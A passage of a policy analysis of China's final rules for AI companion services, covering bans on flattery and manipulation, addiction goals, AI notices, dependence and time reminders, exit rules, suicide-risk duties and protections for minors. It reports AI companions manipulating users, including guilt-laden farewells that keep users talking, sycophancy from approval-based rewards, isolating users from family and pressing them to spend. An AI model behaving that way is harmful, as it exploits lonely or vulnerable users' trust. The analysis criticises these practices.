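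Suppose instead that the companion replies that her sister has never really cared about her, that nobody else understands her as it does, and that she should stay and talk instead of ringing home. It answers this way for weeks whenever she mentions her family, and she tells it that she has stopped taking their calls. This would probably breach the over-catering ban, because the companion claims an exclusive bond, attacks a real relationship and never questions her account, and the chat records contain evidence of the harm. If it also told her that buying a virtual gift would prove her love, and she spent her rent money on it, the manipulation ban would probably apply too.

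A single reply of the second kind is a weaker case, because there may be no dependence or damage yet. Some replies are hard to judge even in context. A user whom China Newsweek calls Cheng Lu grew up believing that she had to be outstanding to deserve love. Her AI companion told her that she deserved to be loved without doing anything. A strict official could call this flattery, and she had come to confide in the companion about almost everything. But she said that feeling accepted had made her less sensitive in her real relationships. If she is right, a reply that looks like over-catering did her some good, and a keyword filter could not detect that.

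### Addiction as a goal

Article 10 of the final measures bars providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social interaction, control users' psychology, or induce addiction and dependence. Article 9 of the draft contained a nearly identical ban, but it used the phrase "design objectives", which became "service objectives" in Geopolitechs's translation of the final text. The new wording better fits decisions made after launch, such as a message campaign to win back users who have stopped logging in.

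This ban depends on what the company was trying to do, whether or not any particular user was harmed. The measures don't explain how to prove that a company meant to make users addicted, and few companies will put that goal in writing, so officials would have to infer it from how the service works.

Usage targets alone are weak evidence, because almost every consumer app tracks how long people stay and how many return. It would be stronger evidence if a company had found in its own tests that a feature was linked to compulsive late-night use, and managers had then kept it because revenue rose. Li Di thinks money is usually the reason products have these problems. By Li's estimate, computing for most emotional companion products costs about ten times their expected revenue, so some let users in free and then use sexual conversation to get them to pay.

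Prompts are better evidence of intent, because they are instructions in plain language. The trial court in the Alien Chat case relied on a system prompt that expressly allowed explicit sex and graphic images, treating it as a sign of what the developers wanted. An official could reason the same way from a prompt instructing a character to sulk whenever the user mentioned friends.

Reward signals, the scores that a model learns to maximise in training, are harder to interpret. A reward for user approval can produce a similar companion to a reward for longer sessions, but only the latter would be fairly direct evidence of a forbidden goal. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings,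 which had probably weakened the signal holding sycophancy in check. A Chinese provider that made the same mistake could truthfully say that dependence was never its goal, but it might still breach Article 8 if the flattery damaged users' relationships. Once the provider's own monitoring had revealed the effect, its claim would also become harder to believe the longer it kept the reward.

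## Telling users it is AI, warning of dependence and letting them leave

Articles 18 and 19 of the final measures should be easier to enforce than the bans on flattery and addiction, because most of what they require appears on the user's screen.

| Mechanism | Trigger | The draft | The final measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI notice | Any use | A "prominent" notice that the user is talking to AI, not a person (Article 16) | "Effective measures" to tell the user this, plus labels on AI-generated content (Article 18) |
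| Dependence warning | Signs of excessive dependence or addiction | A pop-up or similar reminder that AI generates the content; the same reminder at first use and each new login (Article 16) | The same reminder, but only on signs of dependence (Article 18) |
| Time reminder | More than two hours of continuous use | A pop-up or similar reminder to pause (Article 17) | A chat message or pop-up about the time spent, repeated every two hours (Article 18) |
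| Exit | The user asks to leave | Stop promptly; applies only to "emotional companionship services" (Article 18) | Stop promptly and don't prolong the conversation; applies to every human-like interactive service (Article 19) |

None of these reminders locks an adult out. The user can dismiss each one and carry on talking, although minors face separate time limits.

### Telling users that they are talking to AI

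The final measures don't fix the wording, position or frequency of the basic notice. This suits products without a screen. A plush toy, for example, can tell a child out loud that it is a machine.

The CAC probably lost little by dropping the pop-up at each login, because people who open a companion app every morning would soon dismiss it unread. The pop-up at first use made more sense, since a newcomer may not know they are talking to an AI. But a provider that told newcomers nothing would still breach the final text.

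In 法治日报 in November 2026, Cui Jingzi argued that the notice should become real disclosure. Cui would also require providers to explain what the service can't do and any important charges, and would require a service that offers something like counselling to state clearly that it has no professional qualifications. A person who knows that a companion is AI may still overestimate its advice on depression.

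Most people who use companion apps probably know they are talking to AI, but they grow attached anyway, and some developers encourage it. One AI product manager told Zhejiang Daily in June 2026 that a core design goal was to make users forget they were talking to a machine. Yao Rong, an education professor at East China Normal University, told People's Daily Overseas Edition that as conversations continue, children may care less about whether they are talking to a machine and more about getting a response. If Yao is right, the notice gives many attached users information they already have.

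### Does the reminder help lonely people?

The dependence warning reminds the people most attached to the service that it is AI. Liu Xiaochun, an associate professor at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, supported this approach, telling Xinhua that the system should say it is a machine when users start to confuse a virtual bond with a real relationship. Liu also wanted these users to be encouraged to spend more time with friends and family. Article 18 requires only the statement that the service is AI, so a provider can comply without offering encouragement or help.

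Experiments suggest that an AI label changes how people feel. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, had people describe a difficult situation and receive a reply. AI-written replies made recipients feel more heard than human-written ones did, but recipients felt less heard when they believed that a reply came from AI. By making a companion less comforting, the label may weaken a lonely user's unhealthy attachment, or it may leave them with less support and nothing to replace it.

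In *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo (2026) see little reason to expect that reminders will protect people who knowingly sought out a chatbot. They argue that reminding isolated people that their one source of support isn't human could make them lonelier. This is an opinion article, so it identifies a plausible harm without measuring how often it occurs. It is still a serious objection to Article 18, which requires this reminder for people who already show signs of dependence and doesn't provide for any test of whether it works.

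A trial could settle much of this. Providers could randomly give users who show signs of dependence either the reminder alone or one that also suggests calling a friend, then compare the two groups' loneliness and use a month later. Both versions would satisfy Article 18.

董 and 汪 propose that regulators consider mental condition when deciding which users are vulnerable. That would help with the reminder, because one user may barely notice it while another finds it painful. But the provider would have to know a good deal about each user's state of mind.

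### Deciding who is dependent

Article 11 of the draft would have required providers to be able to recognise a user's state, assess the user's emotions and degree of dependence, and intervene if they found extreme emotion or addiction. The final measures drop the duty to assess dependence. Their Article 10 requires providers to have "security capabilities", including the ability to warn of excessive dependence and to guide users on emotional boundaries. Article 18 requires the pop-up when the provider "discovers" signs of dependence.

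Geopolitechs describes a general shift in the final text from high-risk users to high-risk services and functions, and this change fits the description. Read alone, Article 18 might even reward a company for not looking, since it can't discover what it never checks. Article 10 makes that a poor defence. A provider with no means of noticing dependence could hardly claim to be capable of warning about it. The final text therefore still requires some monitoring, but a provider no longer clearly has to assess every user. (The duty to identify users in danger is separate.)

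Neither the draft nor the final measures set a threshold, such as a number of hours or messages, after which a user counts as dependent. The AI law scholar Zhang Linghan told Southern Metropolis Daily in July 2026 that this was the greatest difficulty in applying the measures. Zhang said there was no quantitative standard for when an AI is "inducing addiction" or when a user's emotions call for human intervention, so platforms risk being too strict or too lenient.

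Suppose an app has 100,000 users, 2,000 of whom are dependent on it. Its detector performs respectably, catching 80 percent of the dependent users and wrongly flagging 5 percent of the others. It would send 1,600 correct warnings and 4,900 mistaken ones, so about three in four warnings would go to the wrong person. A stricter detector would send fewer mistaken warnings but miss more of the people the rule is for.

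If the reminder is harmless, many false alarms are acceptable and a provider should set the threshold low. If it hurts lonely people, as Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear, a low threshold is much harder to justify. The CAC needs to know more about how the reminder affects users before it can choose a sensible threshold.

Zhejiang Daily found that most of the psychiatric clinics it visited in Zhejiang had no dedicated service for AI dependence, and that even leading mental health hospitals in Hangzhou and Ningbo were still working out how to treat it. The newspaper said AI dependence is harder to spot than compulsive gaming because it can look like study or office work. In one case, a girl in her last year of middle school came to rely on an AI app over a few months, first for schoolwork and then as a confidant. Her mother realised how serious it was only when the girl had withdrawn socially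 and could barely attend school.

Another case in the same investigation would be even harder for a usage counter to detect. A bank executive with an anxiety disorder kept asking AI about his condition, sometimes waking at night to check, until he relapsed. Each check may have lasted only minutes. He may have been using a general assistant that the measures don't cover, but someone using a companion service could easily behave the same way.

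### Watching for dependence without reading everything

The draft would have required providers to assess users "on the premise of protecting personal privacy", and the final Article 10 lists both privacy protection and dependence warnings among the capabilities providers must have. Neither text explains how to detect dependence while protecting privacy. The strongest evidence of dependence is often in the chats, for example when a user writes that she has stopped seeing her friends. To find it, the provider has to analyse conversations that people may not have shared with anyone else.

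Checking usage records is less intrusive than analysing conversations. A provider could look at session length, time of night and how often someone returns after saying goodbye. But these records can't distinguish a dependent user from a night-shift worker who chats at 4 a.m. A sensible compromise would be to start with usage records and have software examine the chats only when the pattern looks worrying. The provider could then keep only the result, not a running profile of the user's moods. Even this result needs protection, because a record of emotional dependence may count as health information.

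Providers could also give users a short, voluntary in-app version of the questionnaires researchers already use to measure emotional dependence on chatbots. This would reveal less about users than continuously analyzing their chats, but the most attached users might not answer honestly, especially if they feared losing their companion.

Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told National Business Daily on the day the measures took effect that private one-to-one conversations are particularly hard for officials to supervise. An inspector can confirm that the pop-up exists, but would have difficulty knowing whether it reaches the right users without access to chat or usage records.

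### One evening under both texts

The time reminder requires no diagnosis because a clock triggers it. Suppose an adult logs in to a virtual partner app at 19:30, after a day away, and talks for three hours.

| Time | What happens | The draft | The final measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19:30 | She logs in again | AI notice, plus a pop-up stating that AI generates the content | AI notice |
| Just after 21:30 | She passes two hours of continuous use | Reminder to pause | Reminder to mind the time |
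| 22:00 | She writes that she no longer needs her friends | AI pop-up if the provider identifies a tendency to dependence; further intervention if it finds addiction | AI pop-up if the provider discovers signs of dependence |
| 22:30 | She asks to leave | The service stops promptly | The service stops promptly and doesn't prolong the conversation |

The final text is gentler at 21:30 because the provider reminds the user of the time and leaves the decision to her, instead of advising her to pause. It also lets the provider put the reminder in the conversation. A companion could mention in its usual voice that two hours have passed and that she has work tomorrow, which she might take more seriously than a pop-up. It could also tell her that two hours have flown by because they are so happy together. That would mention the time but encourage her to stay, so an official could reasonably question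 whether it counted as a reminder.

If she stayed until midnight, the final measures would require a second reminder just after 23:30. People's Daily Overseas Edition reports the Chinese wording as "每超过2小时", meaning each time use exceeds two hours, and the Japanese translation by シティユーワ法律事務所 has the same repetition. Geopolitechs's English translation omits it, referring only to a user who continues "for more than two hours". Under the draft, one reminder per session would probably have been enough, because the Chinese text has no word for "each".

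The measures don't define what interrupts continuous use. Suppose she leaves at 21:20 to make tea and returns ten minutes later. If the app only paused its clock, the reminder would come just after 21:40. If it restarted the clock, the reminder wouldn't be due until 23:30, and she could log off at 22:30 after talking for two hours and fifty minutes without seeing one. A company could defend either method, but the second would interrupt fewer sessions. The reminder would also be delayed if the clock restarted when she moved from her phone to her laptop or chose another character.

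China's 2007 anti-addiction system for online games addressed a similar problem by adding up a minor's time online and resetting the total only after five hours offline. A national standard for AI companions could work in a similar way, with a shorter reset period for adults. Counting total daily use would be better still, because it would also catch a person who talks for 90 minutes before work, at lunch and at night.

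### Is two hours the right measure?

The evidence links heavy chatbot use with poorer wellbeing, but it doesn't show that use becomes harmful at two hours. The most relevant trial is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It followed 981 people who sent ChatGPT more than 300,000 messages over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

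People who chose to use the chatbot more each day were lonelier at the end of the trial, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people. The researchers didn't randomly assign the amount of use, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more. Most participants used it for only minutes a day, so the trial can't show how people are affected after two hours with a virtual partner.

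More surprisingly, participants assigned personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less emotionally dependent than those assigned open-ended ones, while among heavy users, non-personal conversations were associated with more dependence. This raises some doubt about the exclusions for work assistants and question-answering tools, since some people may come to depend on a chatbot mainly because it helps them think or work.

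*New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (杨, 2026) reports similar findings on heavy use from a longer study in Finland, which followed nearly 2,000 chatbot users over two years. Companions could ease loneliness, but long-term use was associated with more anxiety and depression. The cause is uncertain here too, since people whose mental health is getting worse may turn to a companion more.

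There is even less evidence that time reminders change behaviour. YouTube now shows teenagers full-screen reminders to take a break or go to bed, and TikTok has strengthened its warnings. Users can still scroll past them, and their effect is unclear, according to Fast Company Middle East's *YouTube is doubling down on ‘bedtime’ reminders. Do they work?* Xue Jun likewise called the effect of the Chinese measures unknown.

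OpenAI has voluntarily added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* reports that the company measures success by return visits rather than session length. This removes one reason to keep people talking, but a dependent user who returned 20 times a day for five minutes each time would count as a success by that measure and never trigger China's two-hour reminder.

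Yao Rong thinks that showing pop-ups doesn't necessarily fulfil a platform's duty, and that officials should also look at whether the product's design draws people into talking longer and what the company does once it finds a risk. This is the right approach to the two-hour reminder, which is easy to add. If a company's own data showed that nearly everyone dismissed the reminder and kept chatting, it would be poor evidence that the company was trying to prevent dependence.

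### Leaving the conversation

The exit rule has better evidence. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells across six popular companion apps. In about four in ten, the chatbot answered the goodbye with an emotionally manipulative message. Some messages made the user feel guilty for leaving or hinted at something they would miss, and others ignored the goodbye or described physically holding the user back.

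The researchers then tested these tactics in controlled chat experiments with 3,300 American adults. Manipulative farewells increased users' activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The tactics also made people more likely to feel manipulated and to want to leave the app for good, so a company that complies with the exit rule may lose some usage but keep more customers. The participants had no long attachment to the chatbot, so the effect on someone who has talked to the same character for a year could be larger or smaller.

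Article 19 requires providers to stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave, whether through the on-screen window, by voice, by keyword or in another way. They can't obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. The draft had already banned obstruction but didn't mention voice, which matters for toys and speakers that may have no window to close.

Replying "You're leaving already?" and asking another question, or promising to tell the user a secret if they stay, would probably breach the article. A plain "good night" should be fine because the word "promptly" allows some time for it, although Cui Jingzi wants the system to respond at once and without emotional pressure.

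The measures don't list the words that count as a request to leave. Ant Design, a widely used Chinese set of interface guidelines, offers a practical model. It treats "exit", "cancel", "stop", "never mind" and "goodbye" as commands that end a conversation, and it advises against asking for confirmation unless the user would lose significant progress. A role-play app would need more care, because "stop" or "goodbye" may be a line in the story. The app could keep a permanent exit button and recognise one unmistakable phrase that always ends the conversation. When the user's meaning is unclear, it could ask a single neutral question, but asking again after a clear yes would prolong the conversation.

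Article 19 doesn't cover messages sent after the user has left. A companion could stop at 22:30 as required, then send a notification at 22:40 saying it can't sleep without the user. To act against this, an official would have to use the ban on making dependence a goal of the service. Compliance with a rule against unprompted messages for several hours after a goodbye would be much easier to check than a company's aims.

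## What a provider must do when a user is at risk of suicide or self-harm

The final measures ban content that encourages suicide, and Article 13 also requires providers to notice when a user is in danger and to respond. This duty complicates the exit rule in Article 19, which requires a service to stop promptly when the user asks to leave and makes no exception for someone who has just talked about suicide. A provider can comply with both articles by letting the conversation end and contacting someone who can reach the user.

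Article 11 of the draft set out a series of escalating responses to a crisis. The final measures keep this structure but change the responses.

| Situation | The draft | The final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Minors and older users must give a guardian's and an emergency contact's details | Users must give "necessary information" such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact |
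| Ordinary use | The provider can recognise the user's state and assess emotions | The provider promptly identifies risks to the user's safety |
| Serious distress | Prepared comforting messages, encouragement to seek help and options for professional help | Comforting content and encouragement to seek help |
| Explicit talk of suicide or self-harm | A human takes over the conversation; the provider promptly tries to reach a guardian or emergency contact | The provider takes "necessary intervention measures" and promptly contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
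| Major property loss | Treated like serious distress | Treated like explicit talk of suicide |

Under the final text, a provider should comfort a user who writes "I can't stand this any more" and encourage him to seek help. If he writes that he intends to kill himself tonight, the provider must intervene and contact someone. A message such as "everyone would be better off without me" falls between the two. It doesn't clearly express an intention, so Article 13 probably doesn't oblige the provider to call his family, but a sensible provider would at least ask him what he means.

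The final wording on help is weaker than the draft's. The draft expressly required options for professional help, but the final measures refer only to "corresponding assistance". A provider could therefore argue that it had complied without showing a crisis line, even though China has had a national psychological support number, 12356, since 2025 and it would be easy to display.

The article requires the provider to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact promptly. The word "necessary" in the article describes the intervention measures, not the duty to make contact. Latham & Watkins also reads it this way, but Han Kun describes the duty as applying "when necessary". A company that relied on Han Kun's summary and decided not to contact anyone would be taking a considerable risk.

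The final measures also drop one of the draft's harsher provisions. Article 23 of the draft required providers that found "major security risks" involving a user to restrict, suspend or end that user's service and report to the authorities. 贾 and 龙 pointed out that the duty depended largely on how officials interpreted that phrase. On a broad reading, a suicidal user could have lost access to an AI companion and been reported to the government. The equivalent article in the final measures covers dangers in the service itself and contains no duty to report.

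### Should a person take over the conversation?

Singer and Sheehan called the takeover requirement "striking and logistically complicated". They also reported an objection from Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law at Yale, that a stranger suddenly joining the chat may push a user deeper into crisis if the user believed nobody else was reading.

This objection is especially strong for companion AI, since many people confide in a chatbot because no human is listening. People who ring a crisis line have chosen to talk to a stranger, so the success of crisis lines doesn't show that an uninvited stranger would help. The draft also didn't specify what training the person needed, or whether the provider had to tell the user that a human had taken over. Hiding the switch would avoid the initial shock, but it would deceive the user, who might never trust the service again after finding out.

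Sofi (2026), in *What China's Emotional AI Rules Get Right About Chatbot Design*, argues that companies offering emotionally responsive AI on a large scale owe their users a duty of care and must employ people to respond in a crisis. According to Sofi, American platforms typically look for self-harm language and then show a standard message with a hotline link, but users can avoid the filter by wording their distress differently. Sofi's more basic criticism is that companion chatbots validate and agree with the user, while crisis intervention requires a therapist to be directive, challenge distorted thinking and tell the person plainly not to act. A chatbot that has agreed with someone for months is badly placed to start doing this.

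It is possible to accept both arguments, because a human can take responsibility for a case without entering the chat.

 

OpenAI does something similar. According to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026), OpenAI's systems and trained reviewers may alert a teenager's linked parents in cases of acute distress and, rarely, the police. The reviewers read the conversation but don't interrupt it.

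The CAC hasn't explained why it dropped human takeover. Geopolitechs lists it among several rigid requirements that the final text relaxed, and attributes the changes to a more pragmatic approach. Pressure from companies is a plausible cause. In a commentary featured in ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, Chen He, a data compliance manager at a Chinese securities firm, expected AI companies to object collectively to the draft and the final version to change a lot. But the specific objection the newsletter discusses is to the rule on training data, so it isn't evidence that companies got human takeover removed.

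Providers may still use human staff. Article 9 requires content management staff suited to the type and size of the service, and the security assessment must cover how the provider identifies and handles extreme situations. A provider that relies entirely on the AI will have to justify that choice in its report to the provincial CAC office.

### How well chatbots handle suicidal messages

Without mandatory takeover, more depends on the AI itself. In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, McBain and colleagues (2025) had 13 clinicians rate the risk in 30 questions about suicide, then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions directly and never answered the very-high-risk ones directly, as the clinicians would want. But the chatbots didn't reliably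 distinguish the levels in between. This is a problem because providers are expected to tell extreme emotion from a clear intention under Article 13.

Products sold for mental health did badly in *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation* (Pichowicz and colleagues, 2025). The researchers sent 29 chatbots a scripted series of messages showing increasing suicidal risk. None met the full criteria for an adequate response, and 14 failed even a relaxed standard. Many didn't give a correct emergency number.

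In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots by posing as teenagers facing suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or drug problems. General assistants responded appropriately about 83 percent of the time, and companion chatbots only about 22 percent. The test covered more than suicide, but the gap is large enough to suggest that companion products need particular attention.

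The evidence in Chinese is more encouraging. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Crisis Detection* (2025), Deng and colleagues tested 64 models on 540 transcripts from a psychological support hotline in Hangzhou. They used the F1 score, which measures from 0 to 1 how well a model finds real cases while avoiding false alarms. The models reached 0.88 for detecting suicidal thoughts and 0.78 for identifying a suicide plan. They were worse at judging the caller's mood, perhaps because transcripts leave out tone of voice. After extra training, a very small version of Alibaba's Qwen model detected suicidal thoughts better than larger models did, so a small company could probably afford a decent detector.

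These studies used models that developers have since replaced, and today's best models probably do better. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an update to GPT-5 had raised the share of desirable responses in its own difficult suicide and self-harm tests from 77 to 91 percent. But a companion app may use a cheaper model, with a persona that makes it more likely to agree with the user. Deng and colleagues tested only whether models could recognise a crisis in a transcript, not whether they could reply well to the person in it.

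### False alarms

Crisis detectors raise false alarms, as dependence warnings do, and the problem is severe because suicidal messages are rare. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That was over a million people a week, since ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to measure because they are rare.

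At the same rate, a companion app with 100,000 weekly users would have 150 such users each week. The table shows the results if its detector flagged 95 percent of them (its sensitivity) and cleared 99 percent of everyone else (its specificity).

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 142 | 998 | 1,140 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 98,852 | 98,860 |
| Total | 150 | 99,850 | 100,000 |

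Only about one in eight flagged users would be at risk. This example uses an assumed accuracy and is not the CAC's reason for dropping the takeover requirement. The share of users at risk could also be higher on a companion app than on ChatGPT, if lonely or distressed people are more likely to use one.

In the same example, takeover would have required about 570 hours of trained staff time a week if each of the 1,140 conversations took half an hour. That is 19 people each spending 30 hours a week in crisis conversations, before allowing for the uneven demand at night. A large company could pay for this, but many start-ups couldn't.

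The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. Most people would ignore an unnecessary comforting message, and some would be annoyed, but an unnecessary call to a parent or spouse would be much worse. At a thousand a week, the app would make about 52,000 of these calls a year. Many of the mistakes would probably come from role-play, where a character in a tragic story may say that he wants to die. Sofi gives the everyday example of someone "dying of embarrassment" and accepts that emergency outreach to people who aren't in crisis can itself do harm.

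A second check would help a lot. The companion could drop the persona and ask the user directly whether they are thinking about suicide, and a trained reviewer could look at the answer. If this step kept 95 percent of the users truly at risk and cleared 90 percent of the others, about 235 users would remain, 135 of them at risk, so more than half the calls to families would be justified. But the app would miss about seven more people in danger, so it should still offer help to everyone it had flagged.

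Dazzi and colleagues reviewed the research in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (2014) and found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who were asked. This is relevant to providers who may worry that a direct question would put the idea in a user's head. Humans asked the questions in these studies, but users who have just raised the subject themselves seem unlikely to react very differently to an AI.

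### Contacting the family

Alerting a relative can save a user's life, but it also tells the relative that the user is suicidal and uses a companion app. The relative may then discover a virtual boyfriend or a secret the user had told only the app. Some users will stop mentioning suicide once they know the provider may contact a relative, which would leave the provider without the warning it needs.

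Article 13 requires providers to protect privacy while they identify and respond to danger, but it doesn't specify what they may tell the contact. China's Personal Information Protection Law allows a company to use personal data without consent when necessary to protect someone's life, health or property in an emergency. That standard supports sending a short message that the company is worried about the user's safety and that the contact should check on them now. It would rarely justify sending the chat itself.

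The alert also depends on details the user entered at registration, perhaps years earlier. Just Security notes that minors can get round identity checks by registering with an adult's ID or phone number. The provider may then have a 14-year-old on file as an adult, with a classmate as the emergency contact. It could text each contact to confirm the number, but this would tell them about the app when there was no emergency. The final measures also don't specify what to do if nobody answers. Calling the police or an ambulance could count as a "necessary intervention measure", but Article 13 doesn't expressly require it.

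Article 13 also requires the provider to intervene and call the user's contact when it discovers that the user faces or has already suffered a major property loss. Under the draft, for most users, providers had to respond to threats to property with comforting messages and offers of professional help. Calling the contact could help someone who is about to send their savings to a fraudster, since a relative may be able to stop the payment.

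The rule works less well after the money has gone. A man who tells his AI companion that he lost 200,000 yuan on shares may be calm, and may have good reasons for not telling his wife yet. Read literally, the article still requires the provider to contact her if she is his emergency contact. It isn't clear that the article would require the same for a user who only hints at suicide. The measures also don't define a "major" loss, and a sum that would ruin one user could barely affect another.

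### When the guardian is the danger

The duty to alert a user's contact on file is most likely to do harm when that person is the reason for the crisis. For example, a 15-year-old who registered with her father's phone number might tell her AI companion that he beats her and that she wants to die. If the provider follows Article 13 mechanically, it will alert her father, who may work out what she has said about him.

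The article contains no exception for this case. But it refers to a guardian "or" an emergency contact, so a provider that has both can reasonably choose the safer one. Providers therefore have good reason to let a teenager name a second adult, such as an aunt or a teacher, and to ask whether it is safe to call home before doing so. They also have reason to leave the decision to a trained person, since a detector built only to find suicidal language could miss the sentence about her father.

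If the father is the only contact, the provider's best option is probably to alert the police or child protection officials. China's law on the protection of minors requires schools, hospitals and other organisations with caring duties to report suspected abuse. A companion app probably isn't one of them, but it can still make a report. The chat records may be important evidence. The draft would have let parents ask a provider to delete a teenager's chat history, but the final measures dropped this power. Geopolitechs had worried about what the teenager would lose. In an abuse case, the parent could also have used it to erase what the child had disclosed.

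Adults can face the same danger. Most have no legal guardian, so the provider will call the user's emergency contact. That person may be a husband who became violent after the user named him. Providers could reduce this risk by making it easy to change the contact and periodically asking users whether the choice is still right.

The penalties may encourage providers to call a user's listed contact even when the user has identified that person as a threat. The measures' highest fines apply when a violation harms someone's life or health, so a company may decide that always calling is safer for itself than explaining later why it didn't. A national standard could let providers skip a contact in such cases, as long as they promptly alert someone else who can help.

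## Protections for users under 18

The CAC changed its rules for children between the December draft and the final measures in April. Article 12 of the draft would have let a child of any age have a virtual partner with a guardian's explicit consent. Article 14 of the final measures bans "virtual intimate relationships", such as virtual relatives and partners, for everyone under 18, even with a guardian's consent. For all other human-like interactive services, a provider needs a guardian's consent only if the child is under 14.

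| Subject | The draft | The final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual partners and relatives | Allowed with a guardian's explicit consent | Banned under 18 |
| Other emotional companionship | Guardian's explicit consent under 18 | Guardian's consent under 14 |
| Content for minors | No separate ban | No content that may lead minors to copy dangerous acts, feel extreme emotions or pick up bad habits (Article 8) |
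| When minor mode starts automatically | The provider identifies a "suspected" minor | The provider identifies a minor |
| Guardian's control of spending | Prevent payments | Limit payments |

The final text is stricter about romance and family role-play, but it gives teenagers aged 14 to 17 more freedom to use everything else.

### What the ban covers

The ban clearly covers a virtual girlfriend but probably not a virtual friend, because if every affectionate character counted as intimate, the rule on consent for children under 14 would apply to almost nothing. But the ban lists relatives and partners only as examples of intimate relationships, so an official could still object to a "best friend" character that tells a child it loves her more than anyone else does.

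The ban on simulated relatives is harder to justify than the ban on simulated partners. It would stop a ten-year-old from talking to an AI version of his dead grandmother, even if his parents and a psychologist thought it would help him. It also means a toy may be presented as a child's friend but not as her big sister, although Article 6 encourages providers to expand in childcare.

One practical argument for including relatives is that developers could otherwise relabel a boyfriend as a brother. In July 2026, Beijing Daily found many characters on companion apps that were described as a "brother", "guardian" or "family member" but listed under romance tags. Some had taken part in hundreds of thousands of conversations.

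### How a provider identifies a minor

Minor mode is older than companion AI. According to 21st Century Business Herald, the CAC issued guidelines in late 2024 that extended the "youth mode" of apps and platforms to devices and app stores, and renamed it "minor mode". In a 2025 law journal article, Liu Xiaochun divided minor mode into identifying the child, restricting what the child can do, and giving parents tools. Liu argued that it lacks the information it needs to work well. Identification is the most important gap, because the restrictions and parental tools don't help a child who is misidentified as an adult.

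Article 12 of the final measures requires providers to collect a user's age at registration, and Article 14 requires them to take "effective measures" to identify minors while protecting privacy. Neither article specifies a method. Some apps ask whether the user is 18 or older. Others ask for a name and national ID number, and a few also look for clues to the user's age in the chat.

Apps vary widely in how they respond to signs that a user is a minor. When a Southern Metropolis Daily reporter told a character on the companion app Zhumengdao "I'm a 12-year-old student", the app immediately required identity verification. When a Beijing Daily reporter claimed to be 13 on Maoxiang, ByteDance's companion app, it showed a warning about a suspected minor, but users could close the warning and continue.

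The draft would have made Maoxiang's approach hard to defend, because it required providers to switch a "suspected" minor to minor mode. The final measures drop the word "suspected", so a company can now argue that a user's remark about being 13 doesn't identify them as a minor, since they may be joking or role-playing. That argument is reasonable for a single remark but weak if the app never follows up, because a warning that a child can dismiss is hardly an "effective measure".

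Once the provider has identified a minor, it must switch the service to minor mode or take other measures under national rules, and it must offer an appeal. The appeal protects adults misidentified as minors, but Article 14 doesn't specify what proof they must give. If a name and ID number are enough, a minor could appeal using a parent's details.

### Inside minor mode

Providers must offer periodic "reality reminders" and time limits. The measures don't define a reality reminder, though it presumably reminds the child that the character isn't a person. They also don't specify how long the time limits should be, so companies have chosen their own. Zhumengdao allows minors 40 minutes a day and reminds them to rest every 15 minutes, while an app tested by The Beijing News allows two hours a day. Both that app and Xingye, a companion app run by the Chinese developer MiniMax, lock minors out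 from 22:00 to 06:00.

Guardians must be able to receive safety alerts, see a summary of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending. The draft required these controls in emotional companionship services, with alerts in real time. The final measures make the controls part of minor mode in every human-like interactive service and require providers to take account of different age groups, but no longer specify real-time alerts.

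Zhumengdao caps a minor's payments at 50 yuan each and 200 yuan a month. A cap limits how much a child can spend but doesn't stop an app from pressuring them to pay. In the minor mode of the two-hour app, the Beijing News reporter exchanged 11 messages with a character and received three suggestions to spend virtual currency. One was an invitation to enter the character's "secret space" and look at a card for 3.5 yuan.

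Zhumengdao also divides minors into three age bands: up to 8, 9 to 15, and 16 to 18. The legal cutoff for signing up without a parent, age 14, falls within the second band. This is allowed, but it means a 15-year-old gets the same few characters as a nine-year-old, including a farming simulator and a simulator of Tang dynasty life.

### A 12-year-old and a 16-year-old

Under the draft, a 12-year-old girl could have talked to a virtual boyfriend in minor mode if her mother agreed, and her mother would have received alerts and set the limits. Under the final measures, no provider may offer her a virtual boyfriend. She can still have an AI friend if her mother consents to the service and, separately under Article 17, to the processing of the girl's data.

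Under the December 2025 draft, a 16-year-old would have needed a parent's consent to use either a virtual partner or an AI friend. Under the measures now in force, a 16-year-old can't use a virtual partner but can sign up for an AI friend without a parent's consent. The app must ask for a guardian or emergency contact and put the user in minor mode, but Article 14 does not require it to tell the parents that their child has joined.

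The rule bars minors from dating an AI, though they can date a classmate. The best defence of the rule is that a classmate has moods, gets bored and sometimes says no, while a company has a financial reason to make sure that a virtual partner doesn't. But this applies almost as well to AI friends, which minors may have. The rule's main advantage is probably that a line between friend and partner is easier to enforce than one between healthy and unhealthy attachment.

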